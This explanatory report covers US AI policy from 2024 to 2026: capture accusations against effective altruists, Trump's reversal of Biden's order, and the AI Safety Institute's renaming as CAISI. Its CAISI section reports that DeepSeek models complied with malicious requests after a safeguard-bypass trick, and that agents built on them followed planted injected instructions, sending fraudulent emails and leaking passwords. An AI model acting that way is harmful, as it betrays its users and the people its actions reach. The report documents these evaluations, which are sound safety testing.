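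### Andreessen's account of his meetings with Biden officials

Marc Andreessen, a former Democrat, gave millions of dollars to help elect Trump in 2024, according to The Daily Signal's *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*. He and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, announced their support for Trump in July. Andreessen explained it more fully that December on a podcast with the journalist Bari Weiss. He said that when he and Horowitz met senior officials in Washington in May 2024, the officials told them not to fund AI start-ups. By his account, the officials said that AI would belong to two or three large companies working closely with the government, which would control them and protect them from competition.

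If Andreessen's account is accurate, it is the best evidence for the commercial version of the capture charge, because in it officials state the intention outright. But it is one man's recollection of private meetings, and he named none of the officials, so no specific official had to respond. MRC Free Speech America, a conservative group that campaigns against what it considers censorship, repeated the claim in 2026 without a response from anyone in the Biden administration.

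The administration's published policies do not match what Andreessen says he heard. Biden's order directed agencies to promote competition in AI and help small developers. Just two months after the meetings, the Commerce Department advised against restricting open models, which start-ups depend on. Confining AI to two or three companies would have required something like a licence to develop it, which Biden never proposed. Officials may have been predicting that high costs would leave only a few leading companies, and Andreessen, who invests in start-ups, could have mistaken the prediction for a plan. Nobody can confirm or rule out this explanation without notes from the meetings or a second witness.

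### Senator Cruz's letters

Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, did the most to turn the charge into official business. On 1 July 2024 he wrote to the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department about the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), which lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) made the letters public a week later.

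Biden's order had called for more than 100 actions, and in April the White House announced that agencies had completed all those due within 180 days, with only 150 new hires for AI work. In his letter to the Commerce Department, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Cruz suggested that borrowed staff might have done the rest. He acknowledged that agencies could also have paused other projects or given existing employees extra duties, and he asked for lists of everyone involved. He complained, correctly, that agencies do not have to report these loans to the government's personnel office, which makes them hard for outsiders to count.

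His evidence of undue influence came from the press. He cited Bordelon's October 2023 report for the claim that critics had "reasonable concerns" about AI fellows. He cited a March 2024 New York Post article for the claim that Dustin Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce Departments. In the headline, the Post accused the movement of "secretly" placing its followers in Biden's White House. Bordelon, however, had found many such fellows on the public website of the nonprofit that placed them.

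From this Cruz concluded that "large AI technology companies" were shaping policy from the inside to suppress competition. The conclusion goes further than his evidence. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, but he had left Facebook in 2008, and Open Philanthropy was a grant-maker, not an AI company. Cruz also called "algorithmic discrimination" an alarmist phrase that bureaucrats used to justify policing AI. Raji and Venkatasubramanian had criticised effective altruists for neglecting algorithmic discrimination, so Cruz was using their criticism against the rules they wanted.

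On 13 September he sent a second letter (also on the Senate Commerce Committee website) to Jason Matheny, the head of RAND. He linked RAND to effective altruism through its grants and through McCauley, the former OpenAI director, and to large AI companies by wrongly describing Open Philanthropy as their "charitable arm". He also presented AI safety as a continuation of the Biden administration's efforts against misinformation, which he considered censorship. His most substantial point was that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress shortly before. RAND's spokesperson had said that RAND only provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

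The third target was the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit. FedScoop reported that on 21 November 2024 Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about whether the Centre should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to disclose it. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), the Centre had commented on federal proposals, spoken at a Senate forum, lobbied policymakers and organised a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute.

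In the passages his office published, Cruz complained about European regulation and left-wing social policy, and did not mention effective altruism. His legal argument has a gap. The law requires agents to register, but Cruz called the Centre a "principal" and concluded that the Centre itself should register. Holding a conference with a British agency also does not show that the agency directed the Centre's work.

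Cruz's party was in the minority, so he could request documents but not compel anyone to produce them. The Justice Department announced no action against the Centre before Garland left office in January 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) returned to the letters about borrowed staff and reported no findings from them. Cruz's office did not respond to the paper's request for comment. Ben Buchanan, a Biden adviser who had joined the White House on loan from Georgetown University, told the paper that he had answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. Still, the letters had put the accusations on Senate letterhead, and Cruz became chairman of the committee in January 2025.

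### The Republican platform of 2024

As early as December 2023, Trump had promised at a rally in Iowa to cancel Biden's order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans. Senator JD Vance, a former venture capitalist, made the argument about large companies at a Commerce Committee hearing in July 2024. He said that the chief executives who came to Congress warning of AI's dangers often ran companies that were already ahead, and that rules made under pressure from them would probably benefit those companies. Trump chose Vance as his running mate a few days later.

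In its platform, adopted on 15 July, the party promised to repeal Biden's order, which it called "dangerous", because it "hinders AI Innovation" and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The party would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, was not surprised. He said in Nextgov/FCW's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order* that Biden had politicised the issue by issuing a 110-page order instead of working with Congress, where the two parties had been making bipartisan progress.

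Two weeks later Cruz tried to have the order rescinded through an amendment to an AI bill. The Commerce Committee blocked the amendment 14 to 12, along party lines (Communications Daily, *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO*, 2024). In his opening statement to the committee, published as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, Cruz blamed "Big Tech and the Radical Left".

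The platform did not mention effective altruism, extinction or borrowed staff in its promise or its reasons. Investors had been making the complaint about innovation since 2023. The complaint about left-wing ideas best fit the order's provisions on discrimination and civil rights. Those were the provisions effective altruists had done least to promote, and the movement's first critics had wanted to strengthen them.

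## The reversal of federal AI policy in 2025

### Sacks, Krishnan and Kratsios

After winning the 2024 election, Trump gave the main AI posts in his White House to two investors and a veteran of his first administration. On 5 December, he named David Sacks "AI and Crypto Czar". Sacks had been chief operating officer of PayPal and chief executive of the software company Zenefits, and he co-hosted All-In, a podcast popular with technology investors (Nover, *Meet David Sacks, the new White House AI czar*). He ran a venture capital firm, Craft Ventures. Fortune (2024) reported that he had raised money for Trump at his San Francisco home in June 2024 and was close to JD Vance.

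Sriram Krishnan, the senior policy adviser for AI, had managed products at Microsoft, Facebook and Twitter. In 2021 he became a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, where he invested in AI and cryptocurrency, according to the Milken Institute's *Sriram Krishnan*. The firm's founders had done the most to spread the commercial version of the capture charge.

The Trump administration's preference for light AI regulation was older than the quarrel with effective altruists. In 2020, when Michael Kratsios was the government's chief technology officer, the administration told agencies to avoid rules that needlessly held AI back. Kratsios had previously worked for the investor Peter Thiel. After Trump's first term he joined Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data, and he later became the president's science and technology adviser.

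None of the three could issue binding rules. An order that Trump signed in his first week put Sacks and Kratsios in charge of reviewing Biden's AI policies and writing a plan to replace them. Krishnan had no such authority, but he helped write the plan.

Sacks worked part-time as a "special government employee", a status that the law limits to 130 days of work in any twelve months. In September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) published a letter asking whether he had exceeded the limit.

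Reports differ on when David Sacks left his role as AI and crypto czar. Bose reported for Reuters on 26 March 2026 that Sacks had told Bloomberg Television that day that his time in the role was over. An administration official confirmed this to Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*. But CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, from September 2026, dates his departure to May, and a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Trump AI policy adviser Krishnan is giving up White House role*, still called him the czar in June. March is the best-supported date because Sacks himself and an official confirmed his departure that day.

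The confusion may have arisen because Sacks kept much of his influence. He became co-chair, with Kratsios, of the president's council of outside advisers on science and technology, whose members include Marc Andreessen. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Top Trump artificial intelligence adviser to leave the White House*, he then persuaded Trump to delay an order that would give the government early access to powerful new models. Trump signed it weeks later, after officials had cut the access period from 90 days before release to 30.

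Krishnan announced on 6 June 2026 that he would leave at the end of the month. Sacks said Krishnan would continue to help the White House as an outside adviser. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was carrying on the two men's work.

### The revocation of Biden's order

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). It cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, with the AI order listed as item (ggg). Trump justified the whole list by citing diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism". He gave no reason specific to AI and did not mention effective altruism.

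The revocation ended the president's instruction that developers report on their largest training runs. The Commerce Department had begun to require such reports in 2024 but never finished the permanent rule it proposed that September. Other policies survived, because revoking an order does not automatically undo what agencies have done under it. The AI Safety Institute kept working until the department remade it in June, and export controls on chips were based on a separate law. In March the White House told Congress that a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks also remained in effect. That emergency was declared in a 2015 order, which Biden's AI order had amended.

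Trump left some of Biden's other AI policies in place. His list did not include Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, although he ordered a review of all such memoranda. Biden's order on building AI data centres, signed six days before he left office, stayed in force until 23 July 2025, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

Ordinary partisan reversal is enough to explain this decision. Trump had campaigned on cancelling the order, and he cancelled it along with dozens of others that had nothing to do with AI. The investors' complaints probably helped put the promise in the party platform, but a Republican president would have had reason to keep it even without them.

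### Executive Order 14179

Trump gave his reasons concerning AI three days later in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He wrote that the United States must remove barriers to innovation and develop AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order does not mention effective altruism, China or large companies seeking protection.

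The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) added that Biden had imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control" over AI development. This was an exaggeration, since Biden's order had required reports but no licence. Trump went further in December 2025, in an order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which called Biden's revoked order an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

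Executive Order 14179 required Sacks, Kratsios and the national security adviser to review the actions taken under Biden's order and identify any that might hinder American "dominance" in AI. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed. The order also gave the three advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

The order's most specific instruction gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two 2024 memoranda on the government's own use of AI. According to Fortune (2025), Biden's policy had required agencies to show that their AI tools were not harming the public or stop using them. The budget office's replacements, issued in April 2025, cut some procedures but still required agencies to test AI and assess its effects before using it in decisions with serious consequences for people. These rules dealt mainly with discrimination and individual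 rights, not the risk of extinction.

### Vance's speech in Paris

Vance made the capture charge part of the administration's public case on 11 February 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris. He opened by saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities as keeping American AI the world's standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias and helping workers.

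He then said that the people "most aggressively demanding" regulation were very often those who already had an advantage in the market. *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?* (Harrison, 2025) quotes his conclusion that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the public or the incumbent would benefit.

That question follows from Yandle's model and is a sensible one to ask of any rule. But Vance named no company or rule, and his description of the incumbents was already out of date. Although Sam Altman had suggested licensing in 2023, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024.

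Vance did not mention effective altruism or accuse anyone of conspiracy, but his allies went further. The newsletter From the New World cited his remarks to support its claim that top AI companies had colluded to promote a "Doomsayer" narrative. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, drew a milder conclusion. In *Emergency blog post*, he suggested that Vance might want any safety rules to be very light, and he welcomed Vance's interest in protecting American AI from theft. Vance himself had said that he did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window" (The Daily Signal, 2025).

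The speech had no legal effect, but the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration on responsible AI, which more than 60 countries, including China, had signed, according to PBS. The United Kingdom, which had hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023, also declined. Its government complained that the text did too little on national security, so refusing to sign was not in itself a rejection of AI safety.

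### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Its main drafter was Dean Ball, a White House adviser who had opposed SB 1047 as a think-tank researcher. According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, the plan proposes more than 90 actions, and Trump launched it at an event co-hosted by Sacks's podcast, All-In.

The plan was not binding, and most of it was tasks for federal agencies. The legal changes that day came from three orders Trump signed. They sped up permits for data centres, promoted exports of American AI, and required agencies to buy only language models that met the administration's standard of ideological neutrality.

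Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, then the acting national security adviser, signed the plan's introduction. Their main reason for the plan was that the United States had to win a race for global dominance in AI. In Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), Krishnan later defined winning as getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications.

The introduction also makes the charge of regulatory capture. The three men quoted Vance's claim that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyse a promising technology, and said this was why Trump had rescinded Biden's "dangerous actions on day one". Trump had not given that reason at the time, so they were attributing a motive to him six months later. The plan does not mention effective altruism by name. It says Biden's order "foreshadowed" an onerous regime, which nearly concedes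 that the order had not created one.

Some of the plan's proposals matched what investors in start-ups had wanted. It supports open models, because start-ups can adapt them without depending on a larger company, and it proposes a financial market in computing power so that small buyers can avoid long contracts. Other proposals responded to the complaint about left-wing ideas. Under one, the government's standards agency would remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risks.

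But the plan also kept much of what safety researchers had sought. *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists interpretability, evaluations, national security assessments and biosecurity among the plan's priorities. Interpretability research studies how a model produces its outputs. The plan justifies funding it on the grounds that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes advanced AI hard to trust in war. Safety researchers start from the same problem, though many worry more about losing control of the system.

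The plan gave the Pentagon's research agency a programme on interpreting AI systems, keeping them under control and making them harder to trick. It directed the AI Safety Institute's successor to help other agencies test AI systems and to examine frontier models for national security risks. For biosecurity, it proposed that institutions with federal research money buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. None of these measures restored developers' duty to report to the government.

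Many safety advocates were relieved by the plan. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, disliked its talk of a race but called it "pretty good". Anthropic welcomed the plan's support for safety testing and said that many of its recommendations matched the company's own advice to the White House, though it still wanted stricter export controls and a requirement that developers disclose their safety practices. Labour, consumer and civil rights groups opposed the plan most harshly because they thought it had been written for the technology industry.

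### Why the policy changed

The administration funded evaluations and interpretability research, which effective altruist donors had supported for years, and cut references to diversity and misinformation. Officials trying to remove the movement's influence would have had an obvious reason to cut that research. The administration's choices fit the Republican platform's complaint about "Radical Leftwing ideas" better than they fit the charge that effective altruists had captured AI policy.

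Official documents may omit some motives, however, and at least two of the officials did believe the charge. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, and Krishnan wrote that the effective altruism and AI safety lobby had traditionally been allied with the left and was angry about losing influence. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Krishnan also complained of an "AI safety industrial complex". These posts came three months after the Action Plan and concerned a fight over state laws, so they are better evidence of how the two men saw their opponents by then than of why Trump acted in January.

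The technology industry's interests explain more of the plan's content. AI companies had asked for data centres, faster permits and lighter rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, also approved of the new direction, and one of its policy directors, Richards (2025), called Vance's speech a "much-needed paradigm shift". But Sacks and Krishnan came from venture capital and probably needed little persuading. Their appointments may have mattered more than any lobbying that followed.

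Competition with China was a sincere concern, and it explains the plan's emphasis on infrastructure and exports. Sacks said in October 2025 that China was the only other country with the talent and technology to beat the United States in AI. Competition explains less well the end of the reporting requirement, which placed little burden on developers and let the government see how well they were protecting their models from theft. Sacks also oversaw a loosening of Biden's restrictions on chip shipments to China. He and Krishnan could defend that decision only because they counted the spread of American technology as winning the race.

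## How the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The US AI Safety Institute outlasted Biden's AI order by more than four months. In that time it lost its director, narrowly avoided mass dismissals and began dropping the word "safety" from its paperwork.

### An office that could only ask

The institute belonged to NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, which had about 3,400 employees. In March 2024, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer announced that NIST would receive up to $10 million to set up the institute, about a tenth of the cost of one training run at the threshold in Biden's order. More than a year later, in a letter published by Public Knowledge (2025), a coalition of outside groups was still urging Congress to grant NIST's request for another $47.7 million for its AI work.

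The institute could not make a developer hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault, so it relied on agreements. It signed the first two in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company agreed to a framework for giving the institute access to major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would then work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. By the end of 2024, the two institutes had jointly tested one unreleased model from each company.

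Biden set out the institute's duties most fully in a memorandum on AI and national security that October. He made the institute the government's main contact with AI developers and gave it 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their release, if companies cooperated. The tests were to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the building of other dangerous models. The Energy Department kept responsibility for nuclear risks.

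Congress never put the institute into law, so a later administration could remake it with a press release. In September 2024 the Republican-led House Science Committee approved a bill to create a "center" at NIST that would evaluate the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. The bill did not pass Congress.

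### The RAND grant and Paul Christiano

The same committee had been among the institute's first critics, though its complaint was mostly about procedure. On 2 November 2023, three days after Biden signed his order, NIST told committee staff that it meant to fund AI safety research at two outside groups without an open competition. It did not mention the plan at a public meeting two weeks later or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December. In a letter to NIST that December, six committee leaders also complained that outside groups working on AI safety often "hide behind secrecy" and offer no evidence for their claims.

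The letter named neither group. Two anonymous sources quoted in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* named RAND, one of whom worked on policy for a large technology company. They also said RAND's Open Philanthropy money worried the committee. The letter gave their account some support by citing a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of research that had skipped academic peer review. NIST answered that it had made no decisions and was looking at ways to hold a competition.

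This is good evidence that NIST had been careless about procedure, but much weaker evidence that effective altruists had captured the institute. The lawmakers do not seem to have thought so either. Ten weeks later three of the six, Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Zoe Lofgren, joined colleagues in asking for $10 million to establish the institute (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024).

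Critics objected to the choice of Paul Christiano. He had led research at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, and had helped develop the technique that made ChatGPT possible, which trains models on human ratings. He was also close to the effective altruism movement and had said in 2023 that there was perhaps a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people died.

In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST employees were threatening to resign. They feared that the researcher's ties to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity, and one source said that the Commerce Department had rushed him through the hiring process. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, had supposedly ordered the appointment.

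VentureBeat based its story on "at least two sources with direct knowledge", all anonymous. It did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave, and it named nobody who had objected. It had not heard back from Raimondo, Christiano or the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, when it published. One reader pointed out in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *NIST staffers revolt against expected appointment* that the report would be consistent with two disgruntled people, although another still thought it more likely than not to be broadly right. The technology site Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, called the report "controversial" and mentioned its two anonymous sources.

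The only expert named in the article, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, considered Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on weapons risks that Biden had ordered. But he also understood why NIST's scientists might be apprehensive, since they were used to careful measurement and the institute was trying to evaluate "hypothetical risks". Some unease at NIST is therefore plausible, but a staff revolt is unproven.

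Raimondo appointed Christiano in April as head of AI safety. Kelly remained the institute's director, so the Slashdot headline was wrong about who ran it. *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion* lists the other appointments that day, including Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who had written a book on how big philanthropy can undermine democracy. His appointment suggests that the effective altruism movement did not control the institute.

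### From February to June 2025

Kelly announced her departure in early February 2025. Days later the United States went to the Paris summit without anyone from the institute.

On 19 February, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 people at NIST. The plan targeted employees still on probation, which usually lasts a year in a federal job. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) explained that most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new. So were many of the NIST employees who administered subsidies for chip factories. The plan could have removed most of the institute's staff without any official deciding that its work was wrong, so it is poor evidence of a purge of effective altruists.

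The cuts also conflicted with what the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told senators three weeks earlier, when he praised NIST's AI scientists and said he wanted the United States to set AI standards that the world would follow. Safety groups appealed to the administration's own priorities, with Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, calling the cuts "a gift to China". The institute avoided the worst of the cuts.

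In March, NIST changed its agreement with the institute's outside research partners. The new version no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills expected of them, according to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprint of a Wired article. It also dropped work on tracing the origin of content and labelling AI output. NIST instead asked partners to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The 2024 Republican platform had also promised AI rooted in "human flourishing". Apart from the phrase "AI safety", everything NIST removed concerned efforts against discrimination or misinformation, which effective altruists had done little to promote.

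By then, the institute's supporters in Congress had a new argument, competition with China. On 23 May the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on the CCP asked Lutnick to give the institute a larger role in understanding and predicting Chinese progress in AI, according to the committee's *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute’s Role* (2025).

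Lutnick's department had considered keeping "safety" in the name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported in May that an early draft of the announcement left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. When Lutnick announced the change on 3 June, the new name was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Lutnick justified the change in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He added that innovators would no longer be limited by "these standards". But the standards had always been voluntary. Carvao (2025), writing the next day, called Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory", because Lutnick also promised to hold AI systems to national security standards. Lutnick did not mention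 effective altruism, RAND or Christiano.

### The two mandates compared

Lutnick's changes are clearest when his list of tasks is compared with the tasks Biden had given the institute eight months earlier.

| Task | Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | Lutnick's statement, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with AI developers | Main point of contact in government | The same |
| Testing of frontier models | Voluntary and unclassified, before and after release | Voluntary and unclassified; timing not specified |
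| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Included | Included, as examples of "demonstrable risks" |
| Models that act on their own | Included | Absent |
| Bias, privacy and civil rights | Included "as appropriate" | Absent |
| Guidance for developers | On safety, security, trustworthiness and harms to society | On security, along with voluntary industry standards |
| Chinese and other foreign models | Absent | Capabilities, adoption, hidden backdoors and foreign influence |
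| Regulation by other countries | Absent | Resist rules that are "burdensome and unnecessary" |

The center kept the institute's work on weapons and hacking, described in almost the same words. As with the Action Plan, this is evidence against a purge of the movement's concerns, since effective altruist donors had funded research on the same dangers.

The removal of models that act on their own from the list of risks fits the capture charge better, because escape from human control is the danger most closely associated with effective altruists. Lutnick's preference for "demonstrable" risks also fits the charge. Yet he introduced his list with "such as", so the center could still test for other things, and Biden's memorandum remained in force for another year. Lutnick even asked the center to look for "covert, malicious behavior", though only in adversaries' systems, while safety researchers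 look for it in American ones too.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the body's main role as "more or less the same". In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had lobbied to save the body, welcomed the continuation of its "core mission". A month later, Carvao argued that the new name marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition.

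On paper, FedScoop was more accurate about how the center would work, and Carvao about its purpose. The center stayed inside NIST and kept its voluntary agreements. Its subject changed most, moving from the safety of American models towards their security and towards China. The duty to oppose foreign regulation was a new kind of duty, as Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* noted. It makes the center an advocate for the companies whose products it tests, which could give other governments a reason to doubt its results.

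### What the center found in Chinese models

In the AI Action Plan, the White House told the center to study frontier models from China and publish the results. The first report came out on 30 September 2025. The center had compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

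- The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity.
- One American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less on average.
- When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.
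- Software agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their way. In a simulated environment, they sent fraudulent emails and gave away passwords.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Lutnick concluded that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The results show that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, but none of the main findings was of a backdoor. A model that is easy to trick poses a different danger from one designed to act against its users. The tests were ordinary safety research. The old institute had tested American systems the same way, by tricking them into misbehaving, and the center still did. In September 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic described continuing work with the center to find weaknesses in their products.

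A second DeepSeek report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), was less convenient for the administration. According to DeepSeek's own figures, its new model matched American models that were about two months old. The center estimated it was about eight months behind, closer to OpenAI's GPT-5. The center had chosen its benchmarks before seeing any results, and some were private, so a developer could not have trained a model on their answers.

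The center combined the results of many tests into a single estimate using a method that psychologists use to grade exams. The method assigns each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty and rises towards one as ability exceeds it. The center fitted these values to the test results and converted the abilities into scores. Each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so the American model's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high.

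The center also reported that DeepSeek's model was now cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, by up to 53%. In 2025 Lutnick could boast that American AI was better and cheaper. An office that existed only to promote American products would probably have omitted the new comparison.

It has since examined GLM-5.2, a model from another Chinese company, Z.ai. One test in that NIST assessment checked whether 31 publicly known attacks, hidden in emails, calendar events and documents, could take over an agent built on the model.

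### The return of testing before release

Attention returned to American models in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. The model was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software, which made it as useful to attackers as to network defenders. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched it, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, so the government could no longer treat the danger as one company's marketing.

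That month the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, which had not joined the old institute's work with industry. The White House briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans for an executive order. Officials considered a formal government review of new models, while some preferred letting the government see models before release without the power to block them. The administration was still in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a "supply chain risk" two months earlier.

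Axios wrote that the administration had spent its first year dismantling "every meaningful AI safety effort" from the Biden administration. The center is a large exception. It kept its staff expertise and its relationships with companies, so when officials suddenly wanted an arrangement, the department could extend an existing one.

Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June, after Sacks had won a delay in the dispute over early access. A memorandum later that month replaced Biden's. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) justified the change on the grounds that Biden's version had burdened the government with "ideological mandates" and had left the military dependent on single suppliers. The change also removed the written instruction in Biden's memorandum to test whether models could act maliciously on their own. However, the new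 memorandum requires AI systems used by the military and intelligence agencies to be "steerable" and "controllable", so some concern about control remained in policy.

The June order may have changed the center more than Lutnick did. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reported that officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the center to stop publishing its assessments while the administration implemented the order. Testing would move towards a classified system run by national security agencies, and companies would still submit their models. The Standing is a tracking site that summarises events second-hand, so its account needs confirmation.

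The center's leadership was unsettled throughout. In April the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director. It replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still completing his paperwork, according to unnamed sources cited in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). A department official thanked Burns but did not say that his time at Anthropic had counted against him. It may have, given the Pentagon's quarrel with the company, though the department knew where he had worked when it chose him.

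Fall was a safer choice for a Republican administration. He had served in the Energy Department in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a technology research nonprofit, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. He resigned after three months, Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reported on 20 July. The Commerce Department gave CyberScoop no reason for his resignation. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had been sworn in three weeks earlier, took over as acting head.

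The 2025 renaming, which officials justified with complaints about censorship and regulation, had therefore changed the institute's subject more than its substance. Moving to secret testing would change the substance. Outsiders cannot check a classified evaluation, but the old institute's critics in Congress had objected to AI safety researchers who would not show their evidence.

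## How the AI diffusion rule worked

On 13 January 2025, a week before Trump took office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a worldwide rule on exports of advanced AI chips and AI models. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says the rule "may be the most ambitious exercise of technological statecraft in modern history". Companies had until 15 May to comply. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the Trump administration announced shortly before that date that it would not enforce the rule. Nobody knows, therefore, how well it would have worked. Critics called it doomer policy, and whether they were right depends on what officials designed it to prevent.

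### Smuggled chips and data centres abroad

Chinese companies had found ways around the 2022 controls on sales of AI chips to China. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), cited credible public reports that these companies were using subsidiaries in countries the controls did not cover. If large sales everywhere needed a licence, BIS would at least know who had bought the chips and where they were supposed to be.

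Officials also worried about large data centres outside the United States. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips working together for months, and developers planned to build clusters many times larger by 2030. The market research firm TrendForce noted that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were becoming major investors in AI. Earlier controls had kept even small numbers of chips from China. The new rule was meant to keep the largest clusters out of countries where someone might steal the models trained on them or pass the chips on.

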